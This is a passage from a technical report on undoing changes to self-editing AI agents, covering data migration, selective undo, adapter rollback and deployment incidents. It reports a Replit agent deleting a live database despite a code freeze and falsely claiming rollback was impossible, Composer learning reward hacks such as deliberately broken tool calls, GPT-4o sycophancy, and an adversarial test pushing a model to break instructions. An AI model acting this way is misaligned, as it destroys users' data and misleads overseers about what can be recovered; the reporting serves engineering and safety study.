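An agent can also damage its data without any migration. *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026), a blog post in the voice of an autonomous agent named Bob, describes a session in which the agent tried to add a test result to its backlog, a file of scored ideas for future work. It replaced the entire file with the new line, deleting the other 248 lines. The file was still valid text, so the change passed every automatic check.

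Hours later, a routine news digest listed 20 items as new and none as already tracked, which couldn't be true after months of tracking. By then the loss had affected three functions: recognizing old ideas, choosing work when other tasks were blocked, and giving each session its strategic background. In about ten minutes, the agent found the last good copy in Git, restored it and added the new test result.

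The repair kept both the old contents and the new line, which is better than choosing one version of the file. Merging them was easy because the file was text and the useful change was a single line. Merging two hours of database changes would be much harder.

Bob suggests a check that flags any edit removing more than half of an important file. The check would have caught the mistake, but not a slower loss. If each rewrite drops 10% of the remaining text, less than half the file is left after seven rewrites (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%), and no single edit triggers the alarm. The supervisor should also compare the file with a copy from a week or a month earlier.

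*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a more careful conversion in Enoch, open-source agent software that can move an agent's identity, memory and unfinished tasks to another model or machine. Enoch first checks the stored data without changing it and makes a backup. It then replaces the files one at a time and finally writes a manifest file that records the versions of the converted data. If a write or a check fails, Enoch restores the backup.

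The restoration code runs inside the conversion program, so it can't run if the operating system kills that program. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge this limit and report no test of a crash during a conversion. Such a crash is quite likely in practice, because a watchdog will kill a conversion that hangs. The supervisor should write its own note before the conversion begins and remove it only after the manifest is complete. If it finds the note at the next start, it should restore the backup before letting the agent run.

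### Memory written by a faulty version

Even if the old version can read the current data, the faulty version may have added mistakes to it. Suppose the faulty version reads 3/4 as March 4 when its owner means April 3. Over three days, it records that the owner's lease ends on March 4, sets a reminder for February based on that date, and notes that the owner's sister is allergic to nuts. Keeping all of this data would leave the wrong date in place for the repaired agent to use, but discarding it all would also remove the note about the allergy.

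Sorting the memories by where they came from is usually better. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a method that traces what depends on a known faulty memory. The method withdraws conclusions that rest only on that memory, keeps those with independent support, and repeats only the affected steps. In the example, the agent would withdraw the lease date and the reminder, reread the lease, and keep its memory of the allergy.

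This requires somebody to identify the fault first, and the agent to have recorded its sources. Each memory should therefore state which version wrote it, which message or document it came from, and which other memories it used. A supervisor could then apply simple rules:

| What the faulty version stored | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The owner's messages, word for word | Keep them |
| Facts extracted from messages or documents | Extract them again with the restored version |
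| Conclusions and plans based on those facts | Withdraw them until the agent has redone the extraction |
| Records of payments, sent emails and other actions | Keep them, and compare them with the bank or mailbox |

If the agent recorded no sources, the supervisor can set aside everything written since the fault began and let the owner review it. The design by He and Yu has a quarantine for this, which keeps doubtful material in storage but out of the agent's current state.

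Withdrawing a memory does not always stop the memory system from returning it. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems in which none blocked withdrawn records in every case. Two could return the old record ranked above its replacement, although one of them did so only when the testers overrode its default filter. After sorting, the supervisor should therefore ask the agent a few questions whose answers depended on the withdrawn memories.

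### Designs that avoid the conflict

Developers can prevent many of these problems by changing formats only in ways that the older version can handle. OpenClaw lets a release add a table without raising the format number because older versions ignore unfamiliar tables. It allows a new column only if the column may be empty and has no other constraints, so that an older version can still add rows without filling it in.

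To replace a field, developers can spread the change over several versions. The first adds the new field and writes to both the old and new fields. The next reads from the new field but keeps the old one up to date. A later version removes the old field once the supervisor no longer needs any version that reads it.

An older version must be able to open the new version's data and save it without losing anything. One OpenClaw release let a user's profile list several linked accounts, in a format that older versions could open. But an older version may discard the extra links when it saves the profile, and upgrading again doesn't restore them. A test should therefore have the old version open a copy of the new data, change it and save it, and then have the new version open the result.

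An append-only log gives stronger protection. The agent adds every message and event to the end of a file and never changes earlier entries. Each version builds its own database from the log, so a bad conversion can damage only that version's database. Exo also keeps its history this way, and Bob's append-only journals were unharmed when the backlog was lost. A faulty version can still add wrong entries to the log.

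Rebuilding takes time and sometimes money. Sorting Hope's 222,474 public messages into a new table would take about seven and a half minutes at 500 messages a second. If each message needed a model call costing a tenth of a cent, the rebuild would cost about $220. The log's format also has to stay readable. If an owner wants something permanently deleted, the append-only rule needs an exception.

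OpenClaw can also limit how much data a restoration changes. For some migrations, Doctor backs up only the tables that the migration will rewrite. Restoring that backup leaves all other tables as they are, including anything the agent has added to them since. The updater's automatic rollback still uses full snapshots.

| Design | What a rollback loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold messages and jobs during the trial | No messages during the trial | The owner waits, and later faults get no protection |
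| Convert a copy and keep the original | Everything written after the switch, unless the supervisor saved it elsewhere | Twice the storage |
| Use a format that both versions can read and write | New details that the old version doesn't preserve | Developers can't remove old fields for some time |
| Rebuild from an append-only log | Nothing that is in the log | Rebuilding time, and deletion is harder |

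These designs work well together because the log preserves what the owner said, compatible formats make most updates easy to reverse, and a copied database covers the few changes that can't be made compatible. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, requires a release to stop before deployment if some of the data can't be converted, so that the new version doesn't silently drop that data.

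A self-editing agent also needs data formats that stay compatible for longer than one update. If the supervisor's baseline is 47 versions old, compatibility between consecutive versions isn't enough. Whenever a format changes, the supervisor should start the baseline on a copy of the converted data. If the baseline can't read it, the supervisor needs a newer baseline before confirming the change.

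## Undoing a single edit

If an agent edits itself as often as Hope does, restoring the version from before a week-old faulty edit also discards about 46 later edits. The supervisor could instead reverse only the faulty edit, which programmers call selective undo. *Baseline* (2025), a design for versioning data, defines the goal of selective undo as the state that would exist if the undone operation had never happened but all the later ones had.

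### Why a fixed inverse fails

Suppose an edit is meant to raise a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, and the agent stores "set the timeout to 30" as its fixed inverse. This works only if the timeout was 30 when the edit ran. If the owner had set it to 45, the inverse restores the wrong value. If there was no timeout setting, the inverse leaves one in the file. After the edit, the settings file contains only the number 60, so nobody can work out the old value from it.

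*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of changing a setting from 30 to 60 to show that, before an edit runs, a harness must record whether the setting exists and, if so, its value. To undo the edit, the harness restores the old value, or deletes the setting if it didn't exist before.

Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, put the same requirement in mathematical form. They treat an edit *e* as a function that takes the current state *s* and returns both a new state *s*′ and an undo function *g* made for that occasion:

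*e*(*s*) = (*s*′, *g*), with *g*(*s*′) = *s*.

The undo function only has to work on the state the edit just produced. The same edit returns a function that writes 30 if the value was 30 before the edit, or 45 if it was 45.

Their software, Cordis, keeps these undo functions so that it can remove one component from a running program. Many programs can't do this. Of the 100 most-installed extensions for the code editor VS Code, 87 contain executable code, and removing any of those requires restarting the process that runs all the extensions.

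### How EvoUndo tests an edit

EvoUndo gives every self-edit four parts:

- the mutation, which is the edit itself;
- the witness program, which records the old values before the edit runs;
- the recovery program, which uses that record to undo the edit;
- the effect contract, which declares everything the edit changes.

EvoUndo checks the contract by comparing the harness before and after the edit, and it rejects the edit if anything outside the contract has changed. In a test with 300 deliberately incomplete contracts, it caught every undeclared change, and it raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones.

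EvoUndo's main test runs the witness program, the mutation and the recovery program in turn, then compares the result with the starting state. It repeats this from many other starting states. In some, the setting is missing or has an extreme value, or a tool with the same name already exists. Others differ more, with unfamiliar settings or an occupied network port. The language model that writes the recovery program gets feedback from ten of these states. Another 40 are hidden from it, half similar to the ten and half structurally different.

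When EvoUndo compares the restored state with the original, it ignores timestamps and memory addresses, and compares files by their hashes. For middleware, a chain of small programs that each request passes through, both the programs and their order must match. Everything outside the effect contract must be the same as before. The comparison covers only the final state, so a recovery program that briefly deleted a file and then put it back would pass.

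### Why repair prompts fixed none of 197 failures

Sah and colleagues had a model write one edit for each of 600 tasks. The tasks fell into six groups of 100: settings; tools; middleware; event listeners (functions that run when something happens); files and network connections; and combinations of these. Of the 600 edits, 478 improved the agent. Of those 478, 281 passed the recovery test and 197 (41%) failed.

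The researchers then asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, to repair the recovery part of each of the 197 failed edits in up to four attempts, without changing the edit itself. They tried four kinds of feedback, from a general error message to specific hints, and none led to a successful repair. Writing the recovery part again without feedback fixed six. But the same kinds of feedback had fixed between 101 and 117 of 120 faults that the researchers had planted.

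Most of the 197 failures occurred because the recovery language, the set of operations a recovery program could use, covered only settings, prompts, tools and the choice of model. It had no operation for putting middleware back in order, restoring a file or closing a network connection.

To find out how many failures were fixable, the researchers built an oracle, a fixed program with access to information the model didn't have, including the hidden test states. With the original language, the oracle could undo 48 of the 197 edits. With a richer language that included the missing operations, it could undo 191. The oracle failed on the remaining six because of its own flaws, so they may well be recoverable.

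The model then tried again with either language and either general or exact feedback. Exact feedback lists the values that the recovery program failed to restore.

| Feedback and language | Fixed, of the 48 the original language could undo | Fixed, of the 143 that needed the richer one |
|---|---|---|
| General, original | 0 | 0 |
| Exact, original | 38 | 0 |
| General, richer | 38 | 142 |
| Exact, richer | 34 | 133 |

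The zeros in the last column are due more to the missing operations than to any weakness of the model. The 48 edits that the original language could undo are a fairer test of repair prompting. General feedback fixed none of them, while exact feedback fixed most.

Success with the richer language also depends on the model. On a sample of 48 edits that needed this language, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B fixed only 18 with general feedback, while gpt-oss-120b had fixed 47. Exact feedback didn't reduce the number of repairs with Qwen.

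None of the edits in the 100 tasks involving simple settings failed the recovery test, whereas 75 of the 76 useful middleware edits failed it. An agent's supervisor should therefore pay most attention to edits that insert something into an ordered list or open a connection.

All of this took place in a simulated harness. Fixing the edit in advance stopped the model from passing the test by weakening the edit, but also kept it from choosing a change that is easier to undo. A real agent could do that, for example by adding a new prompt file instead of rewriting an old one.

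### Is 19 out of 20 good enough?

EvoUndo accepts a recovery program only if its success rate is convincingly at least 85% in each group of 20 hidden states. Sah and colleagues calculate the lower end of a 95% confidence interval with the Wald formula, where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of states:

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

This gives 0.854 for 19 successes out of 20, which passes, and 0.769 for 18, which fails. For 20 out of 20, it gives exactly 1, which would mean that the program could never fail, but twenty successes don't prove that.

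The Wilson interval is more reliable near 0% and 100%. For a perfect score on *n* states, its lower end is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), which is 0.839 for 20 states. Even a perfect recovery program would therefore need at least 22 states to meet the 0.85 threshold.

Sah and colleagues later pooled the two groups and applied the Wilson formula to all 40 states. Every decision stayed the same, even though the pooled rule is stricter. It requires at least 39 successes out of 40, while the original rule accepts 19 in each group, or 38 in total. No recorded recovery program had exactly 19 successes in each group.

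The complete test is also stricter than the 85% threshold suggests, because a recovery program must first succeed in all ten visible states. If successes were independent, a program that worked from 85% of starting states would pass the complete test only 0.6% of the time (0.85¹⁰ × 0.176²), and one that worked from 95% would pass 32% of the time. Allowing several attempts raises both figures, and during repair the model also received summaries of its hidden results.

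In a separate study of 300 new tasks, 17% of the recovery programs that succeeded in two visible states failed a larger hidden test. None of the programs that succeeded in 20 visible states failed the hidden test, but the 20-state test also rejected 47 programs that would have passed it.

An owner with one agent can avoid much of this uncertainty because the edit will run on one known state. Before installing the edit, the supervisor can apply and undo it on a copy of that state. Testing many starting states matters more when a developer sends the same edit to many agents.

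### Saving only what the edit touches

A simpler method is to save the old values of whatever the edit changes and restore them, without asking a model to write a recovery program. Sah and colleagues compared this with EvoUndo on 300 tasks. In each task, they applied an edit, made a later change worth keeping, and then tried to undo only the edit.

| Method | Later change in a different part of the harness | Later change in the same part |
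|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the touched values | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo never succeeded where restoring the values an edit had changed failed. Saving the old contents is therefore the better choice for prompts, settings and code files. A recovery program could still help with something that has no contents to save, such as an open network connection, but the study doesn't show that EvoUndo is better there.

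Having a model reconstruct lost text works poorly. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) changed the prompt of an airline customer-service agent and then tried to undo the change. When they restored the saved prompt, 95% of test tasks had the same outcome as before the change, the same agreement as between two runs of the unchanged agent. They then hid the old prompt and had a model write three replacements. Agents using these replacements had the same outcome as the original on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent on the same tasks.

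### When later edits depend on earlier ones

Shi and colleagues prove that undoing edits in reverse order is always safe if nothing else has changed the state. Suppose three edits take the agent from state *s*₀ to *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. The third edit's undo function receives *s*₃, the state it was made for, and returns *s*₂, the state the second undo function was made for. The second then returns *s*₁, and the first returns *s*₀.

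Undoing an early edit while keeping later ones is harder. Suppose edit 1 raises the timeout from 30 to 60, and edit 2 raises it from 60 to 90. Undoing edit 1 by writing back 30 would erase edit 2. *Baseline* therefore keeps the later value, so the timeout stays at 90. But the record saved with edit 2 still gives 60 as the old value. If the supervisor later undoes edit 2, the timeout will return to 60, the value from the faulty edit. To prevent this, the supervisor has to change the old value in that record to 30 when it undoes edit 1.

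Even this is correct only if edit 2 was "set the timeout to 90". If it was "add 30 seconds", the timeout without edit 1 would be 60. The supervisor needs to record the operation as well as the values before and after it.

Programmers of shared text editors have worked for decades on how to undo one edit and keep the later ones. According to *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015), the earliest method moved the unwanted operation to the end by swapping it with each later one, then undid it. This fails when the unwanted operation can't swap places with a later one. Another approach is to undo everything back through the unwanted operation, then redo only the later ones.

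An agent's edits can also depend on each other in ways that comparing files won't reveal. Suppose edit 1 adds a calendar tool, and edit 2 adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to use it. The supervisor can remove the tool without touching the prompt, but the agent will keep trying to call the missing tool. Each edit should therefore list the tools, settings and files it relies on. If the supervisor undoes an edit, it should also undo any edits that depend on it or ask the owner what to do.

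Such a list will miss two prompt lines that happen to work well only together. A selective undo may also leave a combination of edits that has never run before, so the result needs its own trial start. If the agent is down, restoring a saved version still comes first.

### Effects outside the system

An edit also changes what the agent does until it is undone. Wang and Qi tested three changed prompts on 50 tasks each. The changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond the usual variation between runs. About as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so the average score barely moved. Undoing a change prevents further effects, but the customers in those tasks would already have received their answers, refunds or cancellations.

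In 1987, database researchers proposed a partial remedy called a saga, which divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that other systems can see the bookings until the cancellations go through, and that some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating step.

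The supervisor's own record of outside actions should include the details needed for compensation:

| Outside action | What to record | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a customer's record | The old contents | Write them back, unless someone has changed the record since |
| Renting a cloud server | The server's identifier | Delete the server, though the owner still pays for the time used |
| Paying an invoice | The payment number | Ask for a refund |
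| Sending an email | The recipient and the text | Send a correction |

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system for relying on a language model to find the inputs for compensating actions, which undo the effects of earlier ones, because the model may invent those inputs. For example, recording a payment's number when the payment is made avoids this problem.

Some actions have no adequate remedy, so the supervisor has to control them before they happen. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into those the system can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. This is sensible, but the owner of a busy assistant won't want to approve every email. A short delay before sending would let the owner or the supervisor stop many mistakes.

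Outside services could also make an agent's actions easier to reverse. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that a service treat an agent's changes as tentative until the agent confirms them, and be able to reverse everything done under one task's identifier. Most services weren't built for this, and few agents are either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

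### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and "the rollback did work", according to a post quoted by the AI Incident Database.

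The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covers database changes. The agent's false statement nearly kept the owner from using it. An agent's supervisor should therefore use its own records to show the owner which saved versions and backups exist.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, had improved its rollback systems and was developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Separating the databases probably helps most, because it keeps an agent's mistakes during development away from customers' data.

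In *Remediation*, Vanlightly compares this with a failure of Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder it had failed to create.

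Vanlightly concludes that an agent may be a poor choice to repair its own mistake, because the same misunderstanding can spoil the repair. A log of the agent's commands would not have saved these files either, since a move can only be reversed if the file still exists. The supervisor needs a copy of the files made before the first command, and should check the disk itself after each step.

### Shepherd's disposable copies

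Often the easiest way to undo an edit is to make it in a copy and throw the copy away. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python system built for this. It records every model action, tool call and file change as an event in a Git-like history. A supervising program can start a branch from any event, with the agent's files and conversation restored to that point. It can later keep or discard the branch.

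Branching is fast because each branch stores only the files that change. It took around 140 milliseconds for containers from 42 MB to 5.8 GB, or about 2–3% of a typical agent step. In 12 tests, returning to the branch point removed every file written after it and kept all the earlier ones. After about 60 stacked branches, the system has to merge some older layers.

According to the project page for *Shepherd*, an agent's work stays a proposal until the user accepts it. If the original folder has changed in the meantime, Shepherd can merge the two sets of changes as long as they affect different files. A self-editing agent could write and test each edit as a proposal, so rejecting one would leave nothing to undo.

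Shepherd helps less with an edit that the supervisor accepted weeks ago. Returning to the event before the edit discards everything that happened since, as restoring a saved version does. Shepherd also can't take back a sent email, but it labels each effect as reversible, compensable or irreversible, so an outside program can stop an irreversible one before it happens.

Shepherd is still an early release. Yu and colleagues have computer-checked proofs for a small model of the event history, but the proofs don't cover the real file changes, the containers or recovery after a crash. An owner who adopts Shepherd should therefore keep ordinary backups outside it.

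## Updates to the model's weights

Some agents also train the model they run on, which changes its weights. If the supervisor has kept the old weight file, copying it back restores the old model exactly. But nobody can review the change by reading it, because comparing the two files shows only long lists of slightly different numbers.

Removing one lesson while keeping the later ones is also hard, because each round of training starts from the weights left by the previous round. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 0, and each lesson moves it halfway to a target. Lesson 1, with a target of 10, moves the weight to 5, and lesson 2, with a target of 20, then moves it to 12.5. Subtracting lesson 1's change of 5 leaves 7.5, but a model trained only on lesson 2 would be at 10. In a real model, many lessons change the same billions of weights. The dependable way to remove a lesson is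 to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, and repeat the later training without that lesson.

Developers of large models have long used checkpoints to recover when a hardware fault or a bad training step ruins the model. They load the last good checkpoint and resume training, sometimes skipping the data that came just before the failure. Such failures tend to show up quickly in the training metrics, but an update that makes an agent slightly too agreeable may not.

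### SEAL, a model that writes its own training text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model decides what to train on. In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A training program adjusts the weights to make the passage and those statements more likely as output, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The paper uses "self-edit" to mean the generated text, not the resulting change to the weights.

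A second loop teaches the model to write more useful statements. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five lists, and each list trains three separate copies of the model. The researchers keep the list whose copies answer best, then train the model to write lists like the 50 winners. One round takes 750 short training runs, or about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, answered more questions correctly than when it trained on statements by the much larger GPT-4.1:

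| Training text | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's statements, before the second loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's statements, after the second loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In another experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it learned to choose. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers knew that all of them could be solved this way.

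Zweiger and colleagues then updated a model on one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, although it never collapsed completely. A supervisor therefore needs stored questions on older lessons as well as new ones. SEAL had not been trained to retain earlier passages, so a better method might forget less.

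SEAL's passages came with questions and correct answers, which an agent's daily work usually lacks. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions. This might work for training, but it would be a poor way to confirm an update, because a model that has misread a passage may write questions whose expected answers contain the same mistake.

Training and testing one of SEAL's updates took 30 to 45 seconds. If an agent updated its weights as often as Hope edits its code, removing a week-old update would mean repeating about 46 later ones, which would take 23 to 35 minutes. The training text for those later updates could still contain the bad lesson, because the model that wrote the text had already learned it. The supervisor should therefore save the original documents and have the restored model write new training text from them.

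### Systems that update weights during use

A few research systems train a model while it works. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a prototype in which one graphics processor runs the model and another trains it on its recent conversations. The system then loads the updated weights into the running server. In the test, an attacking model tried to get the trained model, which has 8 billion weights, to break its instructions, and changed its tactics as the trained model improved.

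After 100 scenarios in five groups, the best training method had raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 27% to 75%. The model's success rate on earlier groups ended an average of 4.2 percentage points below its peak. When the model was given past examples in its input instead of being trained, it resisted 24% of attacks, and the drop on earlier groups was twice as large.

The system reuses each conversation for several updates. With one training method, results improved as the researchers raised the limit to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. The training loop that Fallah and colleagues describe doesn't test new weights before using them, so a supervisor would have to add that step. To measure forgetting, the researchers saved a checkpoint after each group, and such checkpoints could also serve as fallbacks.

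In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), weight updates helped much less than records of earlier attempts. The paper tested a 9-billion-weight model on 109 tasks involving code, databases, everyday apps and a simulated laboratory. The model completed 28.8% of them without learning from earlier tasks, 49.4% with the records in its input, and 51.6% with both records and weight updates. However, agents with only the records often skipped inspecting and verifying their current task, and the weight updates partly restored those habits.

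*No Time Like the Present* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for short summaries that an agent receives during a task. Training on the summaries raised the success rate from 51.4% to 54.3%, while adding the same text to the prompt lowered it to 49.3%. The better method evidently depends on the task and on what the agent is learning. Written notes are much easier to undo than training, because the owner can read them and delete them one at a time. An agent should therefore put a lesson in its notes first, and train on it only if the notes don't help.

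The software company Cursor updates the weights of its widely used coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. For each update, Cursor's engineers collect users' reactions, retrain the model, test it for regressions and release a new checkpoint. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor needs a great many users to detect changes this small.

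Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward, the score that training tries to raise. The engineers had discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed the second problem because Composer was making fewer edits.

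They corrected the reward in both cases. Going back to an older checkpoint would have helped only briefly, because further training with the same reward would probably have taught Composer the same tricks. A supervisor should therefore stop training when it rolls back weights, and resume only after somebody has found what in the training caused the fault.

The company behind Cursor runs the training and decides what to release. Agents that update their own weights during use still seem rare, though nobody has published a count. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that developers mainly apply these training methods before deployment. The Darwin Gödel Machine and MOSS don't change their models' weights, and an agent that runs on a model rented from a provider usually can't.

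### What each saved version costs

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB per version. A checkpoint every five hours would add about 670 GB a day, or 9.4 TB in two weeks.

An adapter is much smaller. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves the model's original weights (the base) unchanged and trains a pair of narrow matrices beside each large one. If *W* is a matrix in the base, the model calculates with

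*W* + *BA*.

For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% of the 67,108,864 in *W*. If the 70-billion-weight model consisted entirely of such matrices, its adapter would take about 550 MB.

| What the supervisor saves | One version | 1,085 versions, as many as Hope's commits |
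|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 GB | 152 TB |
| A rank-16 adapter | 0.55 GB | 0.6 TB |
| Hope's code, for comparison | 7 MB | under 8 GB |

Real adapters can be larger. *Macaron-V1* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes a family of open models for agents. The largest has a 744-billion-weight base and four rank-16 adapters, for chat, agent tasks, coding and user interfaces. Each adapter has 7.69 billion numbers, about 1% as many as the base, and takes up 15 GB at two bytes per number. The share is probably higher here because the base contains many smaller matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 1.6% as many numbers as the matrix. A smaller Macaron model uses rank-64 adapters, each about 11% of the size of its base.

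An agent that will keep training also needs the optimizer's state. AdamW, a common optimizer that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for every number it trains. At four bytes each, these add 560 GB for the full 70-billion-weight model but only 2.2 GB for the 550 MB adapter. If the supervisor restored the old weights but kept the newer averages, the first training steps would move the weights partly in the direction of the discarded training.

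### When removing an adapter restores the old model

As long as the original weights *W* stay unchanged, an agent can remove the adapter *BA* and run the original model again. This reverses the update as completely as switching slots does, and the supervisor doesn't have to copy 140 GB. But removing the adapter also discards all the training stored in it, so the supervisor should save earlier versions of the adapter too.

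A developer can also merge the adapter into the base by replacing *W* with *W* + *BA*, as Mind Lab did for one Macaron model that specializes in coding. Subtracting *BA* afterward doesn't restore the base exactly, because computers round the stored numbers. If they keep three significant digits, for example, adding 0.00123 to 1.00 gives 1.00, but subtracting 0.00123 from that gives 0.999. An agent that merges an adapter therefore needs a full copy of the old base to roll back exactly.

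After the base model is retrained, an existing adapter may have little effect or do harm, because its corrections were fitted to the old weights. Similarly, if a second adapter was trained while the first was active, removing only the first can make the second ineffective or harmful. That removal therefore needs a trial start, as any selective undo does.

If each skill has its own adapter, updates can be undone selectively, to a limited extent. In *WeAct* (2026), an agent switches between adapters for planning, searching and writing as it works, while the base model stays frozen. If the search adapter got worse, a supervisor could restore an older version and leave the other two alone. It should still test all three together, because each adapter also learned how to pass its output to the next step.

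Conversations in progress complicate the switch. A language model caches intermediate results for text it has already read so that it doesn't have to process that text again. *LiveLoRA* (2026) points out that an adapter update makes this cache out of date, and that continuing to use it mixes two versions of the model. Reprocessing the conversation solves the problem but takes longer as conversations grow. During a rollback, the supervisor should clear the cache despite the delay, since otherwise the restored model would rely partly on the faulty model's results.

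### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew a deployed version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made it sycophantic. The update combined several training changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

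None of OpenAI's tests had measured sycophancy, and staff noticed the problem from early use and user feedback only after the update had reached everyone.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. It then spread the full rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would follow later on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days.

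OpenAI replaced the whole model, which presumably also removed any improvements the update had made in memory or recent data. An agent's supervisor could follow the same order, first editing the prompt to limit the harm quickly while it prepares the older weights. OpenAI has since said it will let behavior problems block a release even when the test results look good.

The closest cases from 2026 didn't involve withdrawing released weights. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), so no user had come to depend on it. In April, Anthropic reverted the prompt line that had made Claude Code worse, without changing the weights.

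### Why the model and harness must go back together

Anthropic wrote that line to make one model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. According to Anthropic, it lowered coding quality on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well. InfoQ (2026) reports the same 3% drop for both Opus models, so the line also hurt the model it was written for. But a prompt's effect can differ between models, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic now requires every change to Claude Code's standing instructions to pass a broad set of tests for each model.

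Once an agent has tuned its prompts and tools to a model, the supervisor should restore all three together. Suppose a new model writes dates as 2026-12-05, and the agent edits its calendar tool to accept only that format. If the supervisor restores only the old model, which writes "5 December", every calendar call will fail even though the model and the tool each work on their own. A mismatched prompt can cause subtler problems. For example, an instruction to stop flattering the owner might correct a sycophantic model but make its predecessor needlessly argumentative.

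The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had a much bigger lead with some models than with others. Mind Lab also found that the harness matters when the model doesn't change. It took 122 tasks that its model had failed and searched for harness configurations that would let the model solve them. It found one for every task, whereas the better of two fixed configurations solved only 11. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the search could try many configurations on each task and needed only one to work.

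Companies sometimes design a model and its harness together. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when all three ran in Cursor's command-line tool. Composer's training in Cursor's harness may explain part of that lead, but the comparison doesn't show how much. Macaron's developers give each combination of model and harness its own version, test it, and use experience from running it to build the next one. Developers of other self-editing agents should keep this kind of version record.

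The software that runs the model can also cause a regression. In August 2025, an update to Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, until the company rolled the update back. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recalls Anthropic saying it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. An owner who runs a model locally should therefore record the version of the serving software along with the hashes of the base, adapter and harness.

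### When a provider retires the model

An agent that uses a hosted model can't restore the model's weights, because its saved versions contain only the model's name. Once the provider retires that model, all the versions that use it stop working at once, so keeping more slots doesn't help. An unsupported model name stopped feralghost's agent in a similar way.

The model's name may not identify its weights either. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, all under the same name. If a provider offers fixed, dated versions, the supervisor should record one of those instead of a general name. Otherwise, it should run a few stored tasks every day to detect changes in the model's behavior.

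A provider can also withdraw an update after an agent has adapted to it. An agent that edits itself as often as Hope does would make about 27 edits in four days. Some of those edits might compensate for faults in the withdrawn model, so the supervisor should retest the agent when the old model returns and be ready to restore the agent's pre-update harness.

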